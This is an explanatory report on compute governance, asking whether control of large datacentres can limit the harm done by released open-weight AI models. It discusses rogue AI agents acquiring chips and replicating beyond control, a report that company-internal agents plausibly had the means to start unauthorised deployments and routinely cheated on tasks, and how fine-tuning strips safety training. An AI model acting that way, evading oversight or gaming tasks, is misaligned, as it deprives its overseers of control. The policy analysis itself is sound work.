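# Compute governance as a safeguard: can controlling large datacentres limit what released AI systems can do?

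## What are released AI models, and why is computing power a point of control?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Compute governance uses computing power ("compute") to carry out AI policy. A government can track who holds the specialised chips that AI needs, influence who gets them, or attach conditions to their use. Nobody can take back a published model, but it needs chips to run, and the largest collections of chips are in datacentres, whose owners, locations and electricity use can be traced. Some people therefore propose limiting the harm from released models by keeping large datacentres out of the hands of those who would misuse them, including AI systems that no one controls.

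### Weights, training and inference

Most current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, computers run the network over vast amounts of text and other data and gradually adjust the numbers to improve its predictions. The finished numbers are called weights, or parameters. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive.

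Open source, as programmers use the term, requires publishing a model's weights, its training code and enough information about the data to repeat the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which included the information about the data that the standard definition requires. Users of an open-weight model can therefore change it but could not rebuild it from scratch. The distinction matters little for questions of harm because, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out, the weights are what a person needs to repurpose a model.

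Inference is running the finished model to compute an output from a user's input. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which makes the most detailed case for compute governance, a single training run takes far more compute than a single inference, but the compute needed for inference rises with the size of the model and the number of copies running. With millions of users, inference accounts for most of the total. The paper cites one estimate, from Amazon's cloud business, that put inference at 90% of the workload. Someone can also train a finished model further, for example by fine-tuning it on additional data to add a skill or change its behaviour. This usually needs much less compute than the original training.

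Computing work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Kimi K2.5, Moonshot's model of January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A chip performing a thousand trillion operations a second would need some 180 years to do this, while ten thousand such chips working together with no loss of efficiency would need about a week. AI chips are high-end processors for this kind of work, descended from the graphics cards in personal computers. A datacentre is an industrial building that supplies thousands of them with power, cooling, fast connections and physical security. In *Compute at Scale*, Pilz and Heim (2023) estimated that a typical new datacentre had a capacity of about 20 megawatts, enough for roughly 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, then a leading model. They also estimated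 that between 335 and 1,325 datacentres worldwide exceeded 10 megawatts. Developers trained and ran large models almost exclusively in such places, because hundreds or thousands of chips had to share the work and exchange data at high speed.

### Why nobody can take a release back

Users reach a closed model through the developer's servers, so the developer can filter inputs and outputs, turn customers away, or withdraw the model. *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), contrasts this with an open release, which the developer cannot roll back. Stopping further downloads may slow the spread, but people can still use and share the copies they already have. A theft or leak of closed weights has the same result.

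Safeguards on released models are also weak. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but UK AISI reports that users can undo this training within minutes using a few dozen examples, even when it was designed to resist tampering. Content filters released with the weights are weaker still, because users can just leave them out. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while fine-tuning it for harmless purposes. Licences do little to restrict use either. Meta's terms forbade military use of its open-weight models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway.

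That leaves precautions before release, the most promising of which is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never acquires the knowledge. In work with the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, UK AISI found that such filtering can resist later tampering more than ten times as well as defences added after training. Moonshot seems to have done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, the company cut hacking data before it released the weights. But UK AISI offers no guarantees for any current method, and such precautions protect only against models whose developers choose to take them.

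### Open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies make the strongest open-weight models, led by Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as Kimi K3 with substantial further training. The weights appeared in early November on Hugging Face, the main public repository for models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) makes the GLM series. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release in June 2026, and about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. GLM-5.3 has since followed. Western companies also publish weights. Amazon (2026) released Ergo, now the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December, and the French company Mistral has Mistral Large 4.

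How far these models trail the closed ones depends on how the gap is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026) took each open model's score on a common index and counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights were released, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average lag of four months for the first part of 2026. Its estimate the previous October, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, was three months.

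Open models tend to lag further behind closed ones on tests that developers cannot see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks (standard tests of ability) on the forum LessWrong, estimates a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. A plausible reason is that training targets the public tests, intentionally or not. Amazon's figures show a similar pattern. On DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which no outside developer had seen, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3. Amazon wrote the second test and was launching a competitor to Kimi, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but the choice of tasks alone is unlikely to explain such a large reversal.

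Estimates are closer together for hacking, the ability that bears most directly on datacentre security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did less well. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the newest closed models.

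All these comparisons are with publicly available closed models. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models, which would make the true lag longer. Even so, the lag is a matter of months. If the pattern holds, within a year anyone will be able to download a model that can do most of what today's best public model can do.

### Why regulators look to chips

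A government that wants to influence AI could target data, algorithms, people or compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the most practical of these targets because of four properties.

Large concentrations of computing power are detectable because thousands of AI chips in one place need a special building, heavy cooling and a lot of electricity. The kind of Microsoft datacentre where OpenAI trained GPT-4 probably drew more than 100 megawatts, and only about 140 datacentres of that class existed in 2023.

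Computing power is also excludable: whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, if necessary by unplugging the network cable. Two people cannot use a chip's full capacity at once, whereas any number can use the same algorithm. In the 1970s the United States tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Sastry and colleagues concede that hackers could in theory take over someone else's compute, but expect the owner to expel them easily after detecting the intrusion. They make this large assumption in passing, although any policy that relies on keeping AI systems out of datacentres depends on it.

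Compute can also be measured in a way that a research team's talent cannot. An inspector can count chips and look up each chip's operations per second, memory and speed of communication with other chips.

Finally, the supply chain is concentrated. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chips depend on. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for datacentre graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. New suppliers would need many years and billions of dollars to enter the market, so a rule that binds a few firms covers nearly every AI chip in the world.

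A trained model rates low on the paper's scale for detectability and quantifiability, and only medium for excludability. Once the model is published, it loses even that medium rating, because the developer can no longer stop people from using it.

Sastry and colleagues name three capacities that control over computing power could give a government. Visibility is knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, for instance through a register of chips or reports from compute providers, the companies that own datacentres and rent out their computing power. Allocation is steering compute towards some projects and away from others, as public computing centres for academic researchers and American export controls on chips for China do. Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule. A provider might cut off the offender, or manufacturers might build chips that cannot link up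 in large enough numbers for a prohibited training run. Much of this has not been tried, and some of the hardware does not exist.

In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their own summary of the work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues warn that control over compute could expose private data, entrench large companies and serve authoritarian governments. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious stake in the rules, and they call suspicion about this "healthy". Control over compute also becomes less effective as the compute needed for any given ability falls. Their first recommended guardrail is to exclude small-scale computing, which would leave personal computers and phones outside the system.

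### What remains after the weights are out

Nearly all of this thinking and most of the rules concern models that do not yet exist. For example, the American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, about seventeen times Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Sastry and colleagues deliberately focused on future models because they doubted that regulators could ever find every place where a model was running, since one copy needs relatively little compute and copies spread easily. They also expected some harms to spread far beyond the computer on which the model ran. People can share a design for a pathogen, for example, as easily as any other document. They concluded that governments should step in earlier, while a developer is still assembling the chips to train the model.

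Kimi K3.1 Pro has already been trained, and copies of it are on an unknown number of hard drives. A government that controls datacentres can now affect only the model's further training and its inference.

The amount of compute needed for further training varies widely. Moonshot used a large amount of additional compute to turn Kimi K3 into K3.1 Pro, which raised the model's score on the company's own test of long coding tasks from about 56% to 61%. A group without access to a datacentre would struggle to repeat that. Controls on datacentres might therefore keep rogue users from making a released model much more capable, but no plausible control would stop them from removing its safeguards, which takes only minutes.

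Sastry and colleagues expected that phones and other small devices would not be suited to inference with the most powerful models, which need many chips with fast connections between them. They also acknowledged that engineers can often compress a large model to run on lesser hardware, and that compute governance will work less well on small deployments, especially when the weights are public. They still saw a use for it in identifying who has the capacity to run a model at the largest scale.

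## Why might securing compute limit the harm from a model anyone can download?

Someone with a few servers can run a few dozen copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro at once, while the owner of a large datacentre can run hundreds of thousands. If the damage a model does depends on how many copies are running, a government can limit the damage by controlling chips.

### The argument and its supporters

The full argument has four premises:

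1. The harm a released model can do grows with the amount of compute it runs on.
2. Most of the world's AI compute is in large datacentres.
3. The operators of these datacentres can keep them from rogue use, meaning use by people with harmful aims or by an AI system that nobody controls.
4. Whatever rogue users do with the remaining compute is either tolerable or something that others can counter.

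If all four are true, governments can tolerate the release of powerful models as long as they protect the datacentres.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, come close to defending this argument but stop short of its conclusion. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI. They want to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. States would guard the weights of the most capable models, require safeguards on AI services, and control the chips. They call chip control "compute security", which aims to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Governments would know where every high-end chip was and stop smugglers from delivering chips to rogue actors.

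Hendrycks and colleagues' main evidence that compute matters is a correlation of over 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard benchmarks. But someone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the benefit of Moonshot's training compute for free, so the correlation is weak evidence that a shortage of chips would hold that person back.

Their remarks on economics support the first premise better. They expect a country's power to depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them, because AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) can do the work of a labour force. *Counting AGIs*, a forum essay, applies the same reasoning to human-level general AI. If such AI were so expensive that only a few copies could run, the world would hardly change, but a hundred million copies, each as productive as an American worker,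 would nearly double the American workforce. Harmful work that needs many workers should depend on the number of copies in the same way.

One reader of the strategy argued in an online discussion that publishing a model's weights gives a weak group the same model that a great power has, but does not relieve the group's shortage of chips for inference. The reader also saw an exception, because a model needs only a trivial amount of compute to give clear instructions for a dangerous weapon and some help when the work goes wrong.

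Because of that exception, Hendrycks and colleagues reject the fourth premise for biological weapons. They propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist, because individuals might use it to engineer pathogens. They treat compute security as one of several layers of defence, so citing their strategy to show that open releases are safe once datacentres are secure overstates their position.

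The comparison with uranium also hides a difficulty with the third premise. A terrorist group has to get hold of uranium physically, but it can use a chip from the other side of the world by renting it or breaking into the system that controls it. The group can do this even if the chip is where the government's register places it. Most of the measures in the strategy concern where chips are, but an operator also needs to know who is using them.

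### Why running a model may matter more than having it

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the first premise a more precise basis in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025). Until recently, developers improved their models mainly by training them with more compute. Increasingly, they also use more compute on each task, for instance by letting the model reason longer before it answers. Ord cites an estimate that using ten times as much inference compute on a task can improve performance as much as using three to ten times as much training compute. The gains often level off after a few tenfold increases in inference compute.

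If the best performance comes to require a hundred times as much inference per task, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies at that level. Someone who has stolen or downloaded the weights avoids paying for training but still has to pay for inference, which would now be the larger cost. Ord concludes that open-weight models would become somewhat less useful and less dangerous. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* similarly predicts that terrorists who steal a very expensive model would struggle to find the money or hardware to get much output from it.

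The same trend helps a different kind of rogue user, one who wants high performance on only a few tasks, such as finding information needed for a chemical or biological weapon. Ord points out that such a user has enough compute to run a lot of inference on each task. More models are then good enough, including older and weaker ones that are already public. So heavier inference makes the first premise more plausible for harms that require many copies of a model, but less plausible for harms that require only a few good answers.

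### How many copies can run

The number of running copies has a simple upper limit. Let *U* be the unsecured compute, that is, all the compute that operators cannot keep from rogue use, and let *c* be the compute that one running copy needs. Then the number of copies *N* that rogue users can run is at most

*N* ≤ *U* / *c*

An AI system could copy its weights onto a million hard drives, but the number of running copies would stay the same until it got access to more chips.

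Suppose, as an invented example, that the world has 10 million AI chips, installed eight to a server, and that each server can run 50 agents at once. That makes 1.25 million servers, which can run 62.5 million agents. If 5% of the chips are unsecured, rogue users can run about 3.1 million agents. If better controls reduce the unsecured share to 0.1%, rogue users can run 62,500, which is a fiftieth as many but still as many as the staff of a very large company.

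The invented rate of 50 agents per server does not seem absurd. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025 and used roughly half of its compute that year for inference. At the invented rate, half of those chips would run about 5.4 million agents. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimates about 7 million digital workers by comparing the amount of text that OpenAI's models process in a day with the amount a human worker reads, thinks and writes. A digital worker is a different unit from an agent on a server, so the agreement is only a rough check.

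The number of agents a server can run depends on how fast each of them has to work. A server loads the model's weights once and handles many agents' requests together, but every extra agent slows down the rest. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured this by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents, some of them 200 steps long, and adding agents until the system fell below a target speed. The targets in *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, were 20, 60 and 180 tokens (fragments of words) per second for each agent. The same system could serve more agents when the target was lower. A rogue user with a fixed number of chips would also have to choose between many slow agents and fewer fast ones.

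Limiting compute does not lower the quality of a single answer, because a user with enough chips to hold the model gets answers as good as the same model would give in the largest datacentre. The comparison with uranium fails here too, since less than a critical mass of uranium makes no bomb. Where longer reasoning gives better answers, the user can concentrate the available compute on one question. Ord gives the example of using 1,000 times as much inference on a hard mathematics problem as on an easy one. With the 62,500 agents of the stricter case, a rogue user could do that for about 62 problems at a time. Some harms need neither many copies nor a strong model. *Small models, big threats* (2026) simulates voice-cloning fraud, disinformation and similar campaigns on small open models.

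### Why the limit rises every year

A rogue user can do more with the same chips over time, because the compute needed for a given ability is falling quickly and engineers are making the chips run models more efficiently. *Small models, big threats* compared benchmark results for more than 5,000 models on Hugging Face and found that the model size needed for a competitive score had shrunk more than tenfold in a year. Artificial Analysis saw the software set-ups for running DeepSeek V4 Pro improve almost daily after its release. A September 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page estimates that the two trends together have cut the price of a given level of performance by about 47% per quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 each year.

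The total amount of compute is growing, so even if the unsecured share stays constant, it contains more chips every year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) predicted that the world's stock would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that it tripled in 2025.

If the compute needed per copy falls tenfold in a year while the world's stock of compute triples, the formula implies that a government must cut the unsecured share thirtyfold, from 5% to less than 0.2%, to keep the number of rogue agents of a given ability constant. The tenfold figure may be too high, because small models often do better on public benchmarks than in real work. But even a fivefold fall would require a fifteenfold cut, and no government has a plan to tighten its controls that fast year after year.

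Rogue users won't necessarily catch up with large companies as AI becomes cheaper to train and run. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of cheaper training. More people can afford to train a model of a given ability (the access effect), and everyone can train a better model than before (the performance effect). The same should apply to inference. By the time rogue users can run a million copies of today's best open model, companies with large datacentres will be running far more copies of a better one. This protects people only if defenders can turn their larger supply of compute into effective defences.

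The limit also varies greatly between models. Another report on the Epoch AI page, from October 2026, estimates that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents based on frontier models, or billions based on efficient open models. One-thousandth of those chips would support 33,000 to 171,000 of the frontier agents, but millions of the efficient ones. Released models include the efficient ones, so a control that looks tight when regulators base their calculations on the best closed model may be loose for the models rogue users can get.

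### Who owns the world's AI chips

The second premise is the easiest to check. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were in operation. It converts other chips to H100s by their peak speed at a common kind of arithmetic, so one of Google's newer chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. It also estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the total, up from 63% at the start of 2024, with Google alone owning about a quarter.

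The remaining 29%, about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, belongs to a more varied group, which Epoch AI can describe but not fully break down. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI probably own the largest part. There are at least several dozen of them, including CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Other owners include Chinese companies, businesses that want their own chips for privacy or control, and research institutions such as the American national laboratories. Projects backed by governments outside the United States account for about 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, though companies seem to own most of these projects. The standard figures exclude chips smuggled into China.

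Many of these owners have large datacentres too. CoreWeave's 850 megawatts equal the capacity of more than forty of the typical new datacentres that Pilz and Heim described in 2023. So although ownership is only a proxy for datacentre size, the second premise is sound: most AI chips are in large datacentres, and a few companies own most of those.

How much securing compute helps depends on how small the unsecured share has to be. If the five largest companies secured all their chips, the other owners could leave about one chip in six unsecured and the world's unsecured share would still fall to 5%. For the share to fall to 0.1%, they could leave only one in 290. Governments might reach 5% through agreements with a few dozen large owners. Reaching 0.1% would require nearly every owner to take part, including Chinese companies, small providers and whoever has the smuggled chips, and the five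 largest companies would have to secure almost every chip they own.

Chip owners also do not always decide what runs on their chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and rent the equivalent of about 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100s respectively. It estimates that the five developers with the most compute, including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's supply at the end of 2025. Much of the rest runs advertising and recommendation systems, or is used by the cloud companies' many other customers. An owner can always cut off a customer, but must first know there is a reason to. Rented chips therefore count as secured in the formula only if the owner has some idea of who the customers are and what they are doing.

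Geography makes control easier for the United States government. In May 2025 the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) in *The Compute Coalition*. They call this lead fragile, because American projects are running into limits on electricity, permits and public acceptance while China and the Gulf states are building. Manufacturers have sold most of today's chips since that date, so the share may well have changed.

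Some writers expect compute to become less concentrated. One reason is Pilz and colleagues' access effect. Another is that inference, unlike a big training run, does not need all its chips in one place, so Ord thinks a shift towards inference would reduce the need for giant datacentres. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) describes current policy as resting on a "Big Compute" paradigm, in which the dangerous models are closed and run on large, traceable clusters. It lists five developments that undermine this paradigm: small models, hidden models, augmented models, decentralised computing and open weights.

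The ownership figures have so far moved the other way, but they cover only AI chips. If capable models become small enough to run on ordinary graphics cards, the figures will omit a growing amount of relevant compute.

### Could uncontrolled agents get the chips anyway?

The most direct challenge to the third premise predates these figures. In 2024 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents operate outside anyone's control and acquire the resources to run more and more copies of themselves. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale. If that is right, a government cannot assume that rogue systems will be confined to a negligible remainder of the world's compute.

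Others in the debate were more optimistic about controlling chips. Sceptics pointed out that rogue agents would have far less compute than the leading companies, and that a larger population of agents would be easier to detect. They thought it would be hard to stop agents from making money through crime, but relatively easy to stop them from spending it on compute. One participant disagreed, arguing that many chips were untracked, that a small installation uses little electricity and that agents would need only a few countries with lax rules. But this participant still expected the world to be able to shut rogue agents out of most of the chip supply, and expected the agents' position to worsen as sellers took more care over new chips. The participant did not claim that rogue agents could obtain even 5% of the world's chips, or that spreading alone would let them do great damage.

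The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because a small share of a very large stock is still a lot of chips. Five per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 is a million. At the invented rate of 50 agents for every eight chips, a million chips could run more than 6 million agents, which is a lot, but a small fraction of what legitimate users could run. The optimists are defending a limit on the agents' relative strength. That is a reasonable aim, but it is much less than keeping them out, and it makes the whole argument depend on the fourth premise.

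Since then the evidence on chips has been mixed. The share held outside the five largest companies fell from 37% to 29% between early 2024 and the end of 2025, as optimists would have hoped. But the total grew so fast that the number of chips outside those companies still rose, from fewer than 2.5 million H100-equivalents to about 5.8 million. Most of these chips have respectable owners, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many are open to rogue use, so the most important number in the formula is a guess.

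In February and March 2026, METR studied the agents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI were using internally, with access to each company's most capable internal model. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without the company's knowledge or permission. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* traces the motive to training that rewards agents for appearing to have solved a problem by whatever means, so it need not resemble a desire for freedom. The agents routinely tried to cheat on METR's hardest tasks, and extra compute can help an agent that is trying to finish a task by any means.

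The finding covers small deployments of closed models, so it does not confirm the large-scale replication that METR discussed in 2024. But it does make it harder to divide the world's compute into secured datacentres and an unsecured remainder. The chips were owned or rented by some of the best-resourced AI companies in the world, and the possible rogue users were agents that the companies had put there themselves. An operator who keeps out every intruder may therefore still have to count part of the datacentre as unsecured. The same presumably applies to a provider whose customers run agents on an open-weight model.

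## Which harms need a lot of compute, and which need little?

The harms people fear most from released models require very different amounts of compute, from enough for a few conversations about a weapon to enough to train a new model.

Researchers who test AI systems rarely report how many chips a task took. They report tokens, or what the tokens cost at the provider's prices. As a rough conversion, if an AI chip rents for $2 an hour, a $10 run uses about five chip-hours.

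### How compute buys ability

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* describes two forms of inference scaling, which means spending more compute on each task. An agent can work longer on a single attempt, which gives it time to explore and recover from mistakes, or it can make many separate attempts, only one of which needs to succeed.

The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

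1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts and a 95% chance in three hundred. The average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. *When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, gives the example of a hacking task that a model solves in 1% of runs at $1 a run. A success then costs about $100, which many attackers can afford, even though a 1% success rate sounds harmless. The formula doesn't help with tasks the model cannot do at all, and it assumes that failed attempts have no consequences beyond the money spent on them. Against a real target, a failed attempt may alert the defenders.

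Longer attempts also raise success rates, but each further gain takes more compute than the last. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint project with Irregular, found that success rates on hacking tasks rose by about the same amount each time the token budget doubled. For example, a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, a gain of roughly five percentage points per doubling. About 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even at the higher limit, the average run cost around $10 and every run cost less than $60.

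Newer models make better use of a large token budget. UK AISI estimates that the best models succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens, and on 14-hour tasks when given 50 million. The gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

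The same work found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows almost in proportion to how long a skilled person would take. A minute's work takes thousands of tokens, an hour's takes millions and a week's takes billions. The data come from 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks and vary a lot around the trend. Still, they suggest that harms can be sorted by how much skilled work the AI system has to do itself, multiplied by the number of times it has to do it.

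### Cyberattacks

In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) measured how extra spending affects AI models' performance in hacking and in defence. For hacking, they used Cybench, a public set of 39 challenges from security competitions. Each model tried every challenge three times, with a spending limit of $2.10 per run for most models. The researchers then used the records to check which runs would have succeeded with only $0.80.

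The cheap open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76.1% of the challenges within $0.80 and 86.4% within $2.10. Between the same two limits, the closed model Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 55.6% to 74.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rose only from 91.5% to 94.0%, because it had already solved nearly everything at the lower limit. DeepSeek's model seems to have made up for lower quality by taking more actions. It averaged 145 per run, against 21 for GPT-5.5, and in some runs it found the solution after more than 800. It also never refused a task, whereas Claude Fable 5 refused in all 117 of its runs.

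Extra compute made less difference in a test of defensive work. Kassianik and colleagues asked the models 31 questions about recorded security incidents, which they had to answer by searching logs. Doubling DeepSeek V4 Flash's budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, well within the margin of error. Opus 4.8 scored highest, at 93.9%, with about a seventh as many searches and other actions as DeepSeek's model. This is thin evidence about defence in general, because the incidents come from one old public dataset. GPT-5.5 had probably seen some of the answers in training, since it earned 55% of the points without seeing the logs.

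The hacking results support the idea that more compute increases ability, but they give little support for controlling datacentres. The whole gain came from increasing spending from $0.80 to $2.10, which buys less than one extra hour on one chip at $2 per chip-hour.

Extra spending does not help every model, and seems to be wasted on one that cannot keep making progress. In *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long and difficult software-security tasks, the set-up that cost most per task never had the highest success rate. The open-weight model GLM-5 succeeded so rarely on one hard target that each success cost more than $450. Open-weight models used their full 90 minutes on only 4.6% of tasks, compared with 23.3% for closed models, so they usually ended their attempts early. An open-weight model did better in *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues,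 2026), which tested 26 models on a different security benchmark. Given enough turns, it matched the best closed models at less than a tenth of the cost.

Whole attacks take more compute than single challenges, though still not much. The attack on UK AISI's simulated corporate network has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, while the best closed models completed it in six or seven of ten. According to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of that length cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did not get as far. Even at $85 each, ten attempts cost $850, or 425 chip-hours. UK AISI expects performance to keep improving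 beyond 100 million tokens. But the simulated network has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so an attack on a well-defended company would probably cost more and might not work at all.

Skilled labour used to be the scarce input for hacking. In an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, people with 2025 chatbots and eight hours almost never solved the harder hacking challenges. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, 2026) gave the same challenges to agents running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Those models are closed, but UK AISI rates GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, about level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks.

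Compute starts to matter when an attacker goes after many targets. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that criminals can profit from a low success rate if each attempt is cheap, which makes small and obscure systems worth attacking for the first time. Suppose a criminal group spends $10 on each of 100,000 targets. The campaign costs $1 million and takes 500,000 chip-hours, or about 3,000 chips for a week or 57 chips for a year. A limit on chips would slow such a group but not stop it. The delay could still help, because the owners of vulnerable systems would have more time to fix them.

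### Fraud and influence campaigns

A million personalised messages of 500 tokens each total 500 million tokens. At the invented rate of 50 agents per server, with each agent writing 60 tokens a second, one server would finish the job in about two days. The simulations in *Small models, big threats* suggest that weak models can easily write such messages. Zhuo and colleagues class phishing emails as a much easier task than combining several software flaws into one attack.

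Fraud that relies on long conversations needs more compute. If a fraudster's model has to write 50,000 tokens to win each victim's trust, a million victims would keep a hundred servers busy for two days. A limit on datacentres might begin to matter at that scale, but most campaigns would probably fail before they ran short of chips, because the fraudster would also need a million people willing to talk, accounts that the platforms do not shut down, and a way to collect the money.

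This is mostly arithmetic. It gives a fair idea of what the text costs to produce, but doesn't measure how many people the text would deceive or how many votes it would change.

### Populations of agents, and AI research

Large populations of autonomous agents depend on compute most directly, because each running copy uses chip capacity. UK AISI's figures provide a rough check on the invented rate of 50 agents per server. Suppose each agent uses a billion tokens to do a week of human work. At the token prices from the simulated network attack, a billion tokens cost about $12 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $460 with GLM-5.2. Ten thousand agents working for 50 weeks would then need between 340 and 13,000 chips for a year. The invented rate gives 1,600 chips, which is within that range.

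A rogue group of ten thousand agents could run undetected on a very small unsecured share of the world's chips, since even 13,000 chips are less than a thousandth of the total. Ten million agents would need between 340,000 and 13 million chips, which no one could assemble without large datacentres. Controlling those datacentres would therefore constrain groups of agents big enough to rival a national workforce much more than groups the size of a large company.

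AI research that produces stronger models probably needs the most compute, though the reasoning involved may need fairly little. UK AISI cites a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, making progress that would have taken an engineer weeks. At the prices above, that many tokens would cost at most a few hundred dollars. Testing the ideas takes far more compute, because researchers have to train models to find out whether an improvement works. They then have to train the final model, which for Kimi K2.5 would have taken ten thousand chips at least a week.

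Extra compute at inference can partly make up for less training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability which would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ with enough extra inference. The figures are illustrative, and 10²⁴ FLOP would still occupy a thousand chips for about twelve days. But a rogue group could get a stronger system this way without matching a large company's training run. The group would also escape most existing rules. Ansari points out that the EU's AI Act presumes a systemic risk from models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP but sets no such threshold for inference. Controls on datacentres could cover both training and inference, since the same chips do both.

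### Advice on weapons, and the low-compute objection

Both Ord and Hendrycks et al. recognise that someone trying to make a weapon may need only advice, which takes too little compute for a limit on datacentres to affect it. A laboratory trial now shows how little compute that advice takes. If the worst thing a released model could help someone make is an engineered pathogen, compute governance would not prevent the worst misuse.

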